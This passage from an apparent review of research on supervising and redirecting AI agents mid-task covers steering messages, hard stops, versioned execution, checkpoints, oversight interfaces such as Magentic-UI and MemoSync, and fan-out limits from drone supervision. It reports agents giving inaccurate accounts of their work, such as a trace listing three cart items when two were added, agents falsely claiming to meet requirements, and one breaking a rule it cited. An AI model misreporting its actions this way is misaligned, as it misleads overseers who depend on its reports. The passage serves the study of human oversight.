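Other products work similarly. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes an "immediate" mode that adds a message to the agent's current turn, while Replit's *Message Queue* holds follow-up requests until the agent finishes its current work. In Kiro's *Queue steering*, the agent reads a message at the next safe point, and the software joins waiting messages into one. A supervisor who types "make it 10 per cent" and then "no, 15" before that point should therefore expect the agent to read both together.

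*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source assistant for programming and general tasks that accepts a message at any moment. It adds the message to the conversation before the model's next step, without interrupting the current tool call or discarding earlier work. The same message can steer sub-agents running in parallel, which addresses the gap in the table's last column. Sen tested the assistant on 89 automatically graded programming tasks, and it passed 62.2 per cent of trials. That result doesn't measure how well the assistant follows a message sent partway through a task.

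### Acknowledging an instruction after acting on it

*Nexus* (2026), a paper from Nexilume Research, gives a more detailed procedure for steering. Nexus is a platform for running agents across cloud servers, routers and people's own computers and phones. A developer writes a handler, the program that runs a particular agent, and has to switch on an inbox for unexpected instructions. A steering message then goes through these stages:

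1. The instruction waits in the inbox while the agent finishes its current action.
2. At a safe point, the handler reads the instruction and accepts or rejects it.
3. If the handler accepts it, the change applies to later actions in the same turn.
4. The handler acknowledges the instruction only after applying or rejecting it.
5. If no acknowledgement arrives, for example because the handler crashed, Nexus may deliver the instruction again.

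A supervisor learns more from this acknowledgement than from "message received." But it comes from the same program that made the change, and that program could still be using the old email template.

Because an instruction may be delivered twice, a supervisor can reduce the risk by naming the result she wants. "Extend the offer by a week" adds two weeks if the agent applies it twice, while "end the offer on 30 November" has the same result either way. Programmers call the second kind of instruction idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further intended effect. *Nexus* also advises developers to record which instructions a handler has applied before it acknowledges them.

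An instruction may also arrive too late for the agent to use. Nexus does not carry an unused steering message over to the next turn. It stores queued requests separately, and starts one only if the current turn has succeeded and after rechecking permissions and pricing. A supervisor who sees no acknowledgement should therefore assume that the instruction has not taken effect.

When something needs discussion, the agent can send the supervisor a question and wait. Nexus does not treat an expired question or a lost connection as approval. But the handler may carry on with other work while the question is open, so a question on the screen doesn't prove that the emails have stopped. Whoever writes the handler has to make it hold the emails until the supervisor answers.

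The experiments in *Nexus* concern computing capacity, device permissions and recovery from failures, and none of the three research questions covers how well agents follow steering messages. In six trials, however, the experimenters withdrew an agent's permission to write while it was working, and the software blocked the next write every time. A supervisor with a similar control could withdraw an agent's permission to send emails, which would block further emails even if the model misread her message. It would not recall an email that the agent had already handed over for sending.

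### What a hard stop leaves behind

Suppose the email manager gives a hard stop at minute 29 instead of sending her message. Batch 8 started at minute 28 and takes four minutes, so if emails go out at a steady rate, about 12 of its 50 have been sent. That brings the total sent to about 362, compared with 400 if she lets the batch finish.

She has kept 38 customers from getting the old offer, but she now has to find out which 38. If the agent restarts the batch with the new discount, 12 people will get both offers, and if it moves on to batch 9, 38 people will get neither. The stop may also not have worked. *Nexus* notes that cancelling a program's wait for a remote action doesn't show that the action has stopped. If the agent handed all 50 addresses to an email service at minute 28, the service may keep sending after the agent stops.

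A journal of completed actions makes this easier. Nexus gives each recorded action a permanent identifier and stores its result, so a restarted agent can reuse the result instead of repeating the action. In one experiment, the researchers made worker processes fail during tasks that added entries to a record. Each interrupted task produced six duplicate entries without the journal and none with it. The journal added an average of 0.933 seconds when nothing failed.

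If the agent fails after sending an email but before recording the result, the journal won't show whether the email was sent, so the agent can't determine whether to send it again. If the email service recognises repeated identifiers, the agent can retry with the same identifier and the service will refuse a duplicate. Otherwise someone has to check the service's list of sent messages.

### Replacing a plan without losing useful work

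A hard stop may also not cut off the model's output immediately. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM, a program that runs language models on a server. Across 18 trials in which they cancelled a request, 170 tokens in total from that work still reached the recipient because they were already in a queue. A harness that acted on such output would be following an abandoned plan.

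The researchers, who work at the chip maker NVIDIA, built a modified version called RETIRE around what they call versioned execution. Each attempt at a piece of work has a version number, and only the current version has authority, meaning permission to deliver output or change stored results. In their example, a coding agent is still processing a project's files when the user tells it to keep the existing interface and change only the code behind it. The replacement has five steps:

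1. **Advance.** The harness supplies the revised request, and the server makes version 2 current. From then on it rejects any output labelled version 1, including output already in a queue.
2. **Fence.** The server starts no more work for version 1 and ends the calculations under way at the next safe boundary.
3. **Align.** It compares the two requests to see how much text they share from the beginning. It has stored the results of processing that text in what engineers call a KV cache. Before reusing them, it checks that they are complete and belong to the right user and model settings.
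4. **Resume.** Version 2 starts from the stored results, and the model processes only the text that differs.
5. **Reclaim.** The server frees the memory that version 1 was using while version 2 runs.

Version 1 must be revoked before the agent reuses anything from it under version 2. Otherwise, leftover work from version 1 could alter results that version 2 relies on.

The time saved comes from two places. With an ordinary cancellation and a fresh start, the delay is

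T(abort) = T(tail) + T(full),

where T(tail) is the wait for old work to end and T(full) is the time to process the whole new request. With RETIRE, it is

T(versioned) = T(safe) + T(align) + T(suffix).

T(safe) is the shorter wait for a safe boundary, T(align) is the time spent checking what can be reused, and T(suffix) is the time to process the new text.

In the main test, the old and new requests shared 90 per cent of their text. The median time to the first word of the new response fell from 1.127 to 0.951 seconds, and the median saving across matched pairs of trials was 17.1 per cent. Ending the old work sooner saved 5.6 per cent on its own, and reusing results saved 10.3 per cent.

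Some of RETIRE's larger improvements apply to only part of the process. With one long request, it cut the time needed to end the old work from 3.2 to 0.13 seconds, but the whole changeover only fell from 14.6 to 9.9 seconds. When other users' requests had pushed the shared results out of an ordinary server's memory, RETIRE produced its first new output up to 6.87 times as fast, measured from the end of that competing work, but only 1.19 times as fast measured from the interruption. When the ordinary server still had all the shared results in memory, RETIRE added 1 to 2 per cent to the delay.

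RETIRE helped most when revisions came in quick succession. The experimenters replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes, which contained 24 interruptions, from a month's record of 751 interruptions to coding agents. Across three trials, the ordinary server produced output for only three of the nine final requests, after a median wait of 87 seconds, and delivered about 40,000 tokens of obsolete text. With RETIRE, the server produced output for all nine, after a median wait of 0.4 seconds, and delivered no obsolete text. Few supervisors will revise their instructions that often, but software that revises its own plan might.

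For the email manager, a fraction of a second matters much less than the three minutes her message spent waiting for batch 8. RETIRE also leaves external actions to the harness, so it would not have held back any emails. But a harness could apply the same principle to its tools. If every email carried the version number of the instruction it followed, the sending tool could refuse emails marked version 1 from minute 29 onwards. The manager could also see from a record of the 38 refusals who was still waiting for an offer.

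### Restored files and unrecalled emails

Software can undo some of an agent's finished work by returning to a checkpoint, a saved state of part of that work. According to Anthropic's guide to checkpoints, Claude Code saves one before each user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the latest 100. An agent that works for an hour on one prompt may therefore have only one checkpoint, at the start, and returning to it removes the good edits along with the bad.

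The user can restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only one can create a new mismatch. If she rewinds only the conversation, the agent loses its record of edits that are still in the files. If she rewinds only the code, the agent's context still describes edits that no longer exist.

Claude Code's checkpoints also miss some file changes. They cover edits made with its own editing tools but not changes made by shell commands, and rewinding does not undo most edits by sub-agents. Anthropic recommends also using a version-control system such as Git. KISS Sorcar gives the agent a separate Git branch for each task, a parallel copy of the project's history. The user's own files stay unchanged until she merges the branch, and she can discard all of it instead. But KISS Sorcar can also send Gmail and WhatsApp messages, and discarding the branch does not recall them.

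Restoring files can even make an external mistake worse. Suppose the email agent keeps a file listing everyone it has written to. If the manager restores that file to its state at the start of the campaign, the list will be empty, but the 400 emails already sent will still be in customers' inboxes. An agent that relies on the file will write to all 400 customers again. Mistaken emails and payments require new actions, such as a correction or a refund, and the agent needs an accurate record of what it sent to carry them out.

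### A revision that states what it assumes

The manager based her message on an unstated belief that only 100 emails had gone out. Databases handle a similar problem with optimistic concurrency control. A program reads a record and its version number, prepares a change without locking the record, and saves the change only if the version number is still the same. If someone else has altered the record in the meantime, the database rejects the change and the program has to read the record again.

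A supervisor's message could work in the same way. The following pseudocode is an illustration built on that idea, not a feature of an existing agent:

```
The supervisor's message
    assumes:  no more than 150 emails have gone out
    change:   offer 10 per cent in the remaining emails, with a new code

At the next safe point
    stop sending
    get the number of emails sent from the email service
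    if the number fits the assumption:
        make the change, report it and continue
    otherwise:
        hold
        report the difference
        ask whether to make, amend or drop the change
```

The limit of 150 allows for the 100 emails she remembers and one more batch. At minute 32 the agent finds that 400 have already gone out, so it pauses and tells her. She can still leave the discount as it was when she learns that two-thirds of the customers already have the better offer. If she had looked at the log at minute 29, she would have written "no more than 400", and the agent would have continued without asking her.

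Codex already has a simple check of this kind. Programs such as its extension for the VS Code editor control it through the interface described in OpenAI's *Codex App Server*. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, a program that sends a steering message must name the turn it expects to be active, and the message fails if a different turn, or none, is running. The developers added the check, according to their note *feat(app-server): turn/steer API*, because a user's program might show a turn as active after the server had finished it, and her correction could then start a new turn without her noticing. The check would not have helped the email manager, because her agent was still in the turn she expected and only its progress had changed.

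Nexus comes closer in its browser tool. It numbers each stored observation of a web page and rejects any action that refers to an observation older than the latest. This prevents the agent from acting on an old view of the page only if the software has stored a newer one. If a colleague changes a price and the agent hasn't looked at the page since, the numbers still match. For the same reason, the pseudocode gets the count from the email service rather than relying on the trace.

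A conditional revision protects only against mistakes the supervisor thinks to guard against. The manager might state how many emails she thinks have gone out but never consider whether they share a discount code. Software could help by attaching to every message the state her screen last displayed, such as the log at minute 8. The software would then have to identify which differences matter, or it would stop the agent after every trivial change. No one appears to have tested conditional revisions with language-model agents, so it is unknown how often they would prevent an error or annoy a supervisor for no benefit.

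### Reading the instruction back

Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions over the radio, and the controller listens for mistakes. This read-back can catch a misheard number, but on Flight 965 it did not expose the misunderstanding about the route.

One accident can't show how often read-back catches errors. Even a reliable rate from aviation would be hard to apply to agents, because a language model rarely gets the wording of an instruction wrong. It can repeat the instruction perfectly and still not carry it out, as in the map task. No one appears to have measured how many errors read-back catches when a supervisor redirects an agent.

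A more useful read-back would describe what the agent is about to do. For the email campaign, it might report that 400 customers have the 20 per cent offer, that their code will stay valid, and that the other 200 will get a new code worth 10 per cent. The manager could then notice the unexpected 400 and the code she had forgotten. Unlike a conditional revision, this can reveal a problem she did not foresee. But she has to read it carefully, and the people in *Looks Fine to Me* often accepted flawed work with confidence.

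The agent also has to stop sending emails while it waits for her reply, because otherwise it would send another 50 every four minutes. The table compares the delays, assuming the manager needs two minutes to answer a question and ten minutes to work out who received an email from an interrupted batch.

| Method, starting at minute 29 | Emails with the old offer | Minute the agent resumes or continues under the new instruction | Minute the campaign ends |
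|---|---|---|---|
| Queue for the next turn | 600 | Too late | 48 |
| Steering message | 400 | 32 | 48 |
| Conditional revision, assumption correct | 400 | 32 | 48 |
| Conditional revision, assumption wrong | 400 | 34 | 50 |
| Pause and discuss, or read-back | 400 | 34 | 50 |
| Hard stop | about 362 | 39 | 58 |

A steering message is the quickest way to change the remaining emails, but the manager might have decided differently if she had known the count. Finding that out is worth a two-minute discussion. When an agent is editing files that she can easily restore, the same pause may not be worth her time. A hard stop would delay the campaign by ten minutes and keep only 38 people from getting a discount that is too generous. But if the emails were revealing customers' home addresses to strangers, she should stop the agent at once and sort out the half-finished batch afterwards.

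## Displays that help a supervisor catch up before intervening

A two-minute pause helps the email manager only if she can learn what she needs to know in that time. Designers have tried to show supervisors the important facts without waiting for them to ask. Some displays show the changes a supervisor missed, while others show the agent's goal and reasons, its assumptions, or the likely consequences of stepping in.

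### What changed while she was away

A supervisor can catch up by watching a recording or reading a list of changes. Stacey Scott and colleagues designed replays and event timelines for people supervising drones. St. John, Smallman and Manes built CHEX, a table that lists the history of changes. Someone watching a replay has to spot each change herself, and even at ten times normal speed, the manager's 20 minutes away would take two minutes to watch. With a table, the software finds the changes and she reads them.

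Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested a simpler aid of this kind in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*. They simulated the system that uses a drilling platform's own propellers to hold it in position. The operator has little to do until something fails, and then has to understand the situation quickly.

Twenty-two students learned to watch nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the target position. Some readings could drift or freeze during each five-minute scenario. When an alarm sounded, participants counted how many readings had crossed a limit and how many had changed abnormally, then used those counts to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach". In half the scenarios, they spent the two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated attention test. The display in half the scenarios used arrows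 to mark readings that had risen or fallen significantly, and each arrow stayed on screen after the reading settled.

| | Correct responses | Time to a correct response | Mental effort (0 to 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched throughout, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 49.6 |
| Watched throughout, arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 52.7 |
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 78.6 |
| Interrupted, arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67.3 |

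(The 14.8 seconds is calculated from the overall average for uninterrupted scenarios.)

With the arrows, interrupted participants were almost as accurate as people who had watched throughout, but the arrows saved them only 2.5 of the 12 seconds that the interruption had added. Van der Kleij and colleagues explain that the arrows helped people detect what had changed but not remember what they had been doing. A returning person has to do both, according to a framework by St. John and Smallman.

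The arrows had no measurable benefit for participants who had been watching all along, and some found them annoying and distracting. This group's accuracy was ten percentage points lower with arrows, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their effort rose slightly, but the researchers did not test that change separately.

The task suited this aid unusually well because the correct response depended partly on how many readings had changed. The arrows helped participants see this, while interrupted participants without arrows had to remember numbers from two minutes earlier. The shop manager has a harder problem, because an arrow beside a kettle's price would show her that the price had changed, but not whether the change still fitted the goal she was about to set.

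The results suggest showing a list of changes only when someone returns. Van der Kleij and colleagues propose detecting the return from eye movements, because people who are recovering their awareness scan more objects and look at each one more briefly. Hinss and colleagues also prefer displays that adapt automatically over ones that people switch on themselves, since a tired person may misjudge her own state. An agent's software can use a cruder method, recording when the supervisor last had the agent's window open and listing the changes since then, although an open window doesn't prove that she was looking at it.

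### A familiar place to resume work

The arrows did not solve the problem of the supervisor remembering what she was doing. Hapuarachchi and Edwards hope that a familiar place will help. Their software, Omo, gives each piece of agent work a fixed location. One version uses rooms in the game Minecraft, with the agents' live terminals on the walls, and the other uses desks in a room drawn inside a code editor.

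Omo's designers distinguish three tasks: keeping an agent running, finding its workspace again, and working out its goal, what it has changed and what instruction would make sense next. Existing tools can keep an agent running. Omo is meant to help people find the workspace, and perhaps to remind them what they intended to do there, much as people recall material better in the place where they learned it. The evidence they cite is mixed. Walking through a doorway into another room can cause forgetting, but in one experiment returning to the first room did not restore the memory.

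The room does not show what the agent has changed, so the user opens the Git patch, a list of every line added to or removed from the project's files. In Hapuarachchi and Edwards's worksheet example, the patch shows that the agent never fixed the PDF. During their own work, a label on one desk still read "working" after the agent had reported that it was done. They therefore recommend using status labels only as a hint about where to look.

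Omo also pastes a drafted instruction into the terminal without submitting it, because the terminal may by then be showing a login screen or a request for approval. This gives the user a chance to avoid mode confusion, in which text meant as a new goal is submitted as a response to one of those prompts.

The two developers use Omo every day but say they have no evidence that places help anyone else. They plan an experiment comparing an Omo room with a list of well-named sessions and a stable flat layout, all connected to the same terminals. If the list works just as well, a returning supervisor may need only clear names.

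### What the agent is trying to do, and why

A list of changes can leave the agent's purpose unclear. If the shop agent has lowered one kettle's price while raising all the others, it may have made a mistake or found a pricing rule that the manager forgot. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, use a model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014 to specify what an agent should reveal. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, has three levels, which follow Endsley's:

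- **Level 1** covers the agent's goal and the current situation: "Raising kettle prices by 10 per cent; 18 of 40 saved."
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning: "Skipping the travel kettle because it is out of stock."
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen and how certain that is: "The rest should take six minutes, but two product pages may not load."

The model sorts information by the kind of awareness it is meant to support, not by its effect on decisions. In two experiments, Wright and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they have Level 2 information.

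Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that proposed a different route when the map showed a possible hazard ahead, such as dense fog or heavy traffic. Messages from a commander indicated whether the hazard was real or had cleared. RoboLeader's suggestions were right 66 per cent of the time, so participants had to recognise and reject the other third while also watching camera feeds for threats. Sixty people completed the first experiment, and three others were excused because they fell asleep.

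Each participant saw one of three kinds of message. The first only recommended a detour, the second added the reason, and the third also added when RoboLeader had received the information behind it.

In the first experiment, participants knew about hazards on their current route but nothing about the detour. Giving them the reason reduced what Wright and colleagues call complacent behaviour, measured mainly by how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. Adding the time worsened their performance and made their trust match RoboLeader's reliability less closely.

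This result is awkward because a returning supervisor needs to know how stale the information is, and the time was meant to show that. Wright and colleagues attribute the harm to ambiguity. A report that is ten minutes old may still be true, and participants had to decide how much its age mattered while doing their other tasks. The shop manager would have the same difficulty with "price last checked at 10:05". If the software can recheck the price, telling her it is still £33 leaves her less to work out.

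Some of these mistakes may not reflect complacency, the label that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. A person who accepts a bad detour may have tried hard to judge it and failed. Wright and colleagues also treated quick decisions as a sign of complacency, but people can decide quickly because a choice seems clear. Whatever the cause, the count of wrong acceptances shows that an accurate extra fact can lead to worse decisions.

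### What the agent has assumed

An agent often has to make assumptions about details its instructions leave open. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied whether people notice these assumptions. They used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and edits files. Its trace shows the agent's plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

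In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could get a different price. In another task, a participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

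Participants found the trace long, repetitive and hard to return to. The second study therefore tried three shorter presentations of finished runs:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation version was a short written explanation with links to screenshots.
- The specification had a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, and a list of the agent's assumptions.

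| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that mistake easy, because "open the price page, then add up the tickets" is a sensible plan even if the agent read the wrong price. However, each presentation had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences. Participants also took longest with the specification, and some disliked not seeing the order of events.

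For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked a specification to the full trace. Selecting a requirement or assumption showed the user the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong.

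The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the individual scores and corrects for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The spread was about 61.7 seconds, so

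g ≈ (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.67,

or −0.65 after the correction. Across all answers the saving was only 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent (g = 0.18), or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the right answers.

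When participants missed an error, their confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). That could be worse than having no aid, because a supervisor who feels unsure may look again before sending an instruction. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused the rise. They had prepared the ticks and highlights by hand and followed the agent's own account even where it was false, so an agent that wrongly claimed to have met a requirement got a tick. Ticks based on a separate check of the website might not mislead people this way, but the study did not test them.

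With so few participants, all these estimates are imprecise. A rough 95 per cent interval for the effect on time taken to find errors runs from −1.4 to 0.1, which includes zero. The interval for confidence after a missed error runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero. Participants could also take several minutes to check completed answers, whereas someone redirecting a running agent has to find the false assumption while the agent keeps working.

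### Stopping a run at the rule it cites

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) displays another kind of assumption, the stored rules that a coding agent carries from one session or project to the next. None of the 12 developers interviewed for the paper could see which stored rules their agents were following during a run. Most discovered that a rule was outdated only when they inspected the finished work.

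MemoSync lists the rules it proposes to use before a run, with a short statement of how the agent expects to apply each one. The developer can add or remove rules. As the agent works, it cites rules in its messages. In the paper's example, a developer called Ben is adding a second payment service to an online shop:

1. The agent writes that it is taking the order total from the data sent by the customer's browser, and cites a rule.
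2. Ben moves the pointer over the citation and reads the rule. It requires the shop to calculate the total from its own stored prices.
3. He sees that the agent is breaking the rule it cited, presses "Stop" beside the citation and confirms.
4. He writes a correction and marks it as compulsory for the rest of the run.
5. The agent resumes, and this time calculates the total from the stored prices.

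The citation shows Ben where his correction belongs, so he doesn't have to search the trace for the step that went wrong. But the agent supplies the citations, and it may break a rule without citing it. After each run, MemoSync uses a separate copy of the conversation to review the agent's work against every rule. This review can catch violations the agent didn't cite, but only after they have happened.

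Zhang and colleagues tested the whole system with 132 people, who each built parts of two rental websites. The group using MemoSync earned 59.8 per cent of the available marks, compared with 47.7 per cent for a group whose agent managed its memory automatically and 51.1 per cent for a group that shared an ordinary text file of rules with the agent. MemoSync users inspected the agent's memory about 70 times on average, compared with fewer than ten times in each other group, but did not report a higher workload. The experiment did not compare MemoSync with and without the "Stop" control, so the results do not establish how much stopping and correcting contributed to the better scores.

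The experiment was also meant to measure what participants knew about the agent. After each session, they rated how completely and accurately they thought the agent remembered each stored item. MemoSync users scored 93.6 per cent for the content of these items, compared with 87.1 per cent for users of automatic memory and 76.2 per cent for users of the text file. But every item was fully stored, so the right answer was always the top rating, and someone who trusted the agent blindly would have scored 100 per cent.

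A second measure compared participants' ratings of how fully the agent had applied each item with another language model's ratings. MemoSync users were off by an average of 0.19 points on a five-point scale, and the other groups by 0.42 and 0.38. This is better evidence that MemoSync users understood the agent's work. However, agents in all three groups applied most of the items that people wanted, so participants who simply assumed this would usually have been close.

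Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One stopped a run immediately after seeing the agent cite a wrong item. Another wrote a paper while the agent worked and came back to find that the review had flagged a neglected rule, which they said they would previously have missed. Some wanted fewer requests for confirmation, especially when their instructions were simple.

### What a change would affect

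A supervisor who has caught up still has to predict what her new instruction will do. This is easiest before the agent starts, when there is no finished work to repair, and Magentic-UI lets users review and edit the plan at that stage. But several participants in the first Magentic-UI study changed their minds after seeing a partial or complete result. For example, some wanted to order more food once they had seen the menu.

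During a run, Magentic-UI users can take over the browser, and the agent may revise its plan when it meets an obstacle. Participants liked these revisions, but three wanted to see more clearly how the new plan differed from the old one. Four wanted to return to the step that had gone wrong, change it and continue from there. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest building this feature but did not test it.

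Even a clear comparison of two plans may not show what happens to finished work. "Raise prices by 10 per cent" and "raise prices by 5 per cent" differ by one number, yet the shop agent could follow the correction in three ways. A preview could list the resulting prices before the agent saves anything. For two kettles that both cost £30 originally, it would show:

| What the agent would do | Kettle already raised to £33 | Kettle not yet changed |
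|---|---|---|
| Carry on down the list | £33.00 | £31.50 |
| Start the list again | £34.65 | £31.50 |
| Repair the finished work | £31.50 | £31.50 |

The manager might not think to ask how the agent will treat the first eighteen kettles, but she would probably notice a price of £34.65. As with a conditional revision, the software would have to get the current prices directly from the shop and pause the agent while she read the list.

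Neither the Magentic-UI studies nor the MemoSync experiment tested a preview like this. MemoSync's statements of expected use come close, but they describe how the agent plans to apply a rule without listing the results. The second RoboLeader experiment offers some indirect evidence, because participants could see possible hazards on both the proposed detour and their current route, which let them compare changing the plan with keeping it.

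With this extra information, RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. Adding the time of the report still seemed to encourage hasty decisions, but Wright and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the surroundings may reduce some of the harm from ambiguous explanations. If that holds for other agents, the shop manager may gain more from seeing the prices that would result than from reading why the agent chose them.

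A supervisor can read a preview of forty prices in about a minute. If an instruction would alter four thousand files, the software would have to summarise the effects, and the supervisor could easily miss the one file that should not change.

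## Redirecting several agents at once

Suppose the shop manager adds a second agent. While the first raises kettle prices by 10 per cent, the second writes advertising emails and copies each price from the catalogue. The manager then changes the increase to 5 per cent. The first agent corrects the catalogue, but the emails still advertise a £33 kettle that now costs £31.50. The second agent received no new instruction, and its emails were correct when it wrote them.

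With one agent, the manager had to work out how her change affected that agent's finished work. With several, she also has to consider every other agent that shares a file, a resource or a goal with the one she is redirecting. Two agents make one pair, three make three and five make ten, and n agents make n(n − 1)/2. She needs to know which pairs have something in common, though most may not.

She also leaves the email agent unwatched while she corrects the pricing agent, and attentional tunnelling can keep her on the pricing agent for too long. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues felt "like a quarterback across three sessions" and sometimes missed alerts from two of them when absorbed in the third.

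### How many agents can one person manage?

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can control effectively. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give the basic formula from earlier research on ground robots:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to put it back on course. Suppose each of the manager's agents can work alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of her time. While the first agent works alone, she can attend to ten others, so FO = 10/1 + 1 = 11.

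The formula assumes that she notices each agent's need at once and is always free to deal with it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore added the time that robots spend waiting, which they divided into three parts:

- WTI is the part of the interaction time during which the robot is already performing badly, while the person diagnoses the problem and decides what to do.
- WTQ is time in a queue, while the person deals with another robot.
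- WTSA is time lost because the person doesn't realise that the robot needs attention.

Total waiting time, WT, is the sum of all three. Since IT already includes WTI, they subtract it to avoid counting it twice:

FO = NT/(IT + WT − WTI) + 1 = NT/(IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

If an agent typically waits one minute in the queue and two minutes for the manager to notice its question, FO = 10/(1 + 1 + 2) + 1 = 3.5. The three minutes of waiting cut her capacity from eleven agents to three or four, although each agent still needs only one minute of her time.

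### What the formula leaves out

Neither result is a safe number of agents. With eleven, the manager would spend all eleven minutes of every cycle giving instructions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that people should spend no more than 70 per cent of their time interacting with the machines, which would limit her to seven.

The longer formula has the opposite problem, because it counts each minute an agent waits as a minute of the manager's time. But she spends no time on a question she hasn't noticed, and several agents can wait at once. With 3.5 agents, she would be giving instructions for only 3.5 minutes in every 14. The waiting time also depends on the number of agents, which the formula is supposed to calculate. The formula shows how much waiting matters, but its answer is only a rough guide.

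Mitchell and colleagues point out that the harm from waiting also varies. A drone with spare time in its schedule can wait that long without harm, but if it waits any longer, it misses its target.

A mid-task revision causes a further difficulty, because it can make several agents need attention at the same moment. Suppose the manager of the email campaign has four agents: one sends the emails, one sets the discount at the checkout, one writes the website's banner and one answers customers' questions. When she cuts the discount from 20 to 10 per cent, all four are suddenly working from the wrong figure. If she needs two minutes to check and redirect each one, they wait 0, 2, 4 and 6 minutes, or 12 minutes in total. For n agents the total is

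IT × n(n − 1)/2,

so eight agents would wait 56 minutes between them. Doubling the number of agents has more than quadrupled the waiting.

If she leaves the email agent until last, it will send about 75 more emails with the old offer in those six minutes. If she starts with the checkout agent, those emails will also promise customers more than they get at checkout. She would do better to pause the email agent, or all four, before reading their logs.

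### Four drones and a crowded timeline

Mitchell and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one operator supervised four simulated military drones. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, but the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and make sure each drone attacked its targets on time.

An operator who was running late could ask for a later deadline. The simulation approved the request with probability

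P = 1 − e^(−t/450),

where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request one minute ahead had a 12 per cent chance of success, and one 15 minutes ahead had an 86 per cent chance. Even a successful request could cause trouble, because delaying one attack could make the drone late for every later target.

The experimenters compared four levels of computer support. At the highest level, the computer carried out its decisions unless the operator vetoed them. That level produced the best performance on several measures, but the drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. An operator with little time for each drone may not catch a bad decision before the computer acts on it.

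Mitchell and colleagues found that participants performed worst with a level of support that predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to reduce the load. Participants responded by trying to perfect the schedules of all four drones, when they needed to sort out only the next few minutes, and became overwhelmed. The same could happen to a supervisor whose display shows the consequences of a change for every agent at once.

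Operators' loss of awareness caused most of the total waiting time, regardless of the level of support or how often they had to replan. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that this puts a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Automation can shorten each interaction, but the person still has to keep up with events.

### Watching fifteen, controlling three

How many agents one person can handle depends heavily on what the person has to do. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), experienced operators could supervise up to 15 drones with moderate automation, checking that each was in good working order, but could control only up to three. Controlling a drone meant managing its mission and its equipment, such as a camera, which is much closer to redirecting an agent.

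In the first experiments on how better displays help supervision, five operators monitored five drones by comparing 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist. They could see only one drone's readings at a time and took five minutes to check each drone. When they found a fault, they took an average of 13 minutes to find its source.

Porat and colleagues then put all the drones on one screen and marked every reading as normal, a warning or a fault. Checking a drone now took two minutes, and operators detected faults in five seconds on average. They did equally well with ten drones. But they were no better at finding the source of a fault or noticing that a drone had left its route. The same five people took part each time, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

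Porat and colleagues also compared one operator with a team controlling the same number of vehicles. Teams generally did better, except when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped. In those cases, one operator seemed to have the advantage because a team had to coordinate. If this applies to agents, a company might divide unrelated agents among several supervisors but have one person supervise the agents working on the emails, the checkout and the banner.

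### Help that switches on when attention slips

Another approach, called adaptive automation, gives a supervisor help only when she is struggling. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested it with people who each supervised one drone and one ground vehicle (*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, 2009).

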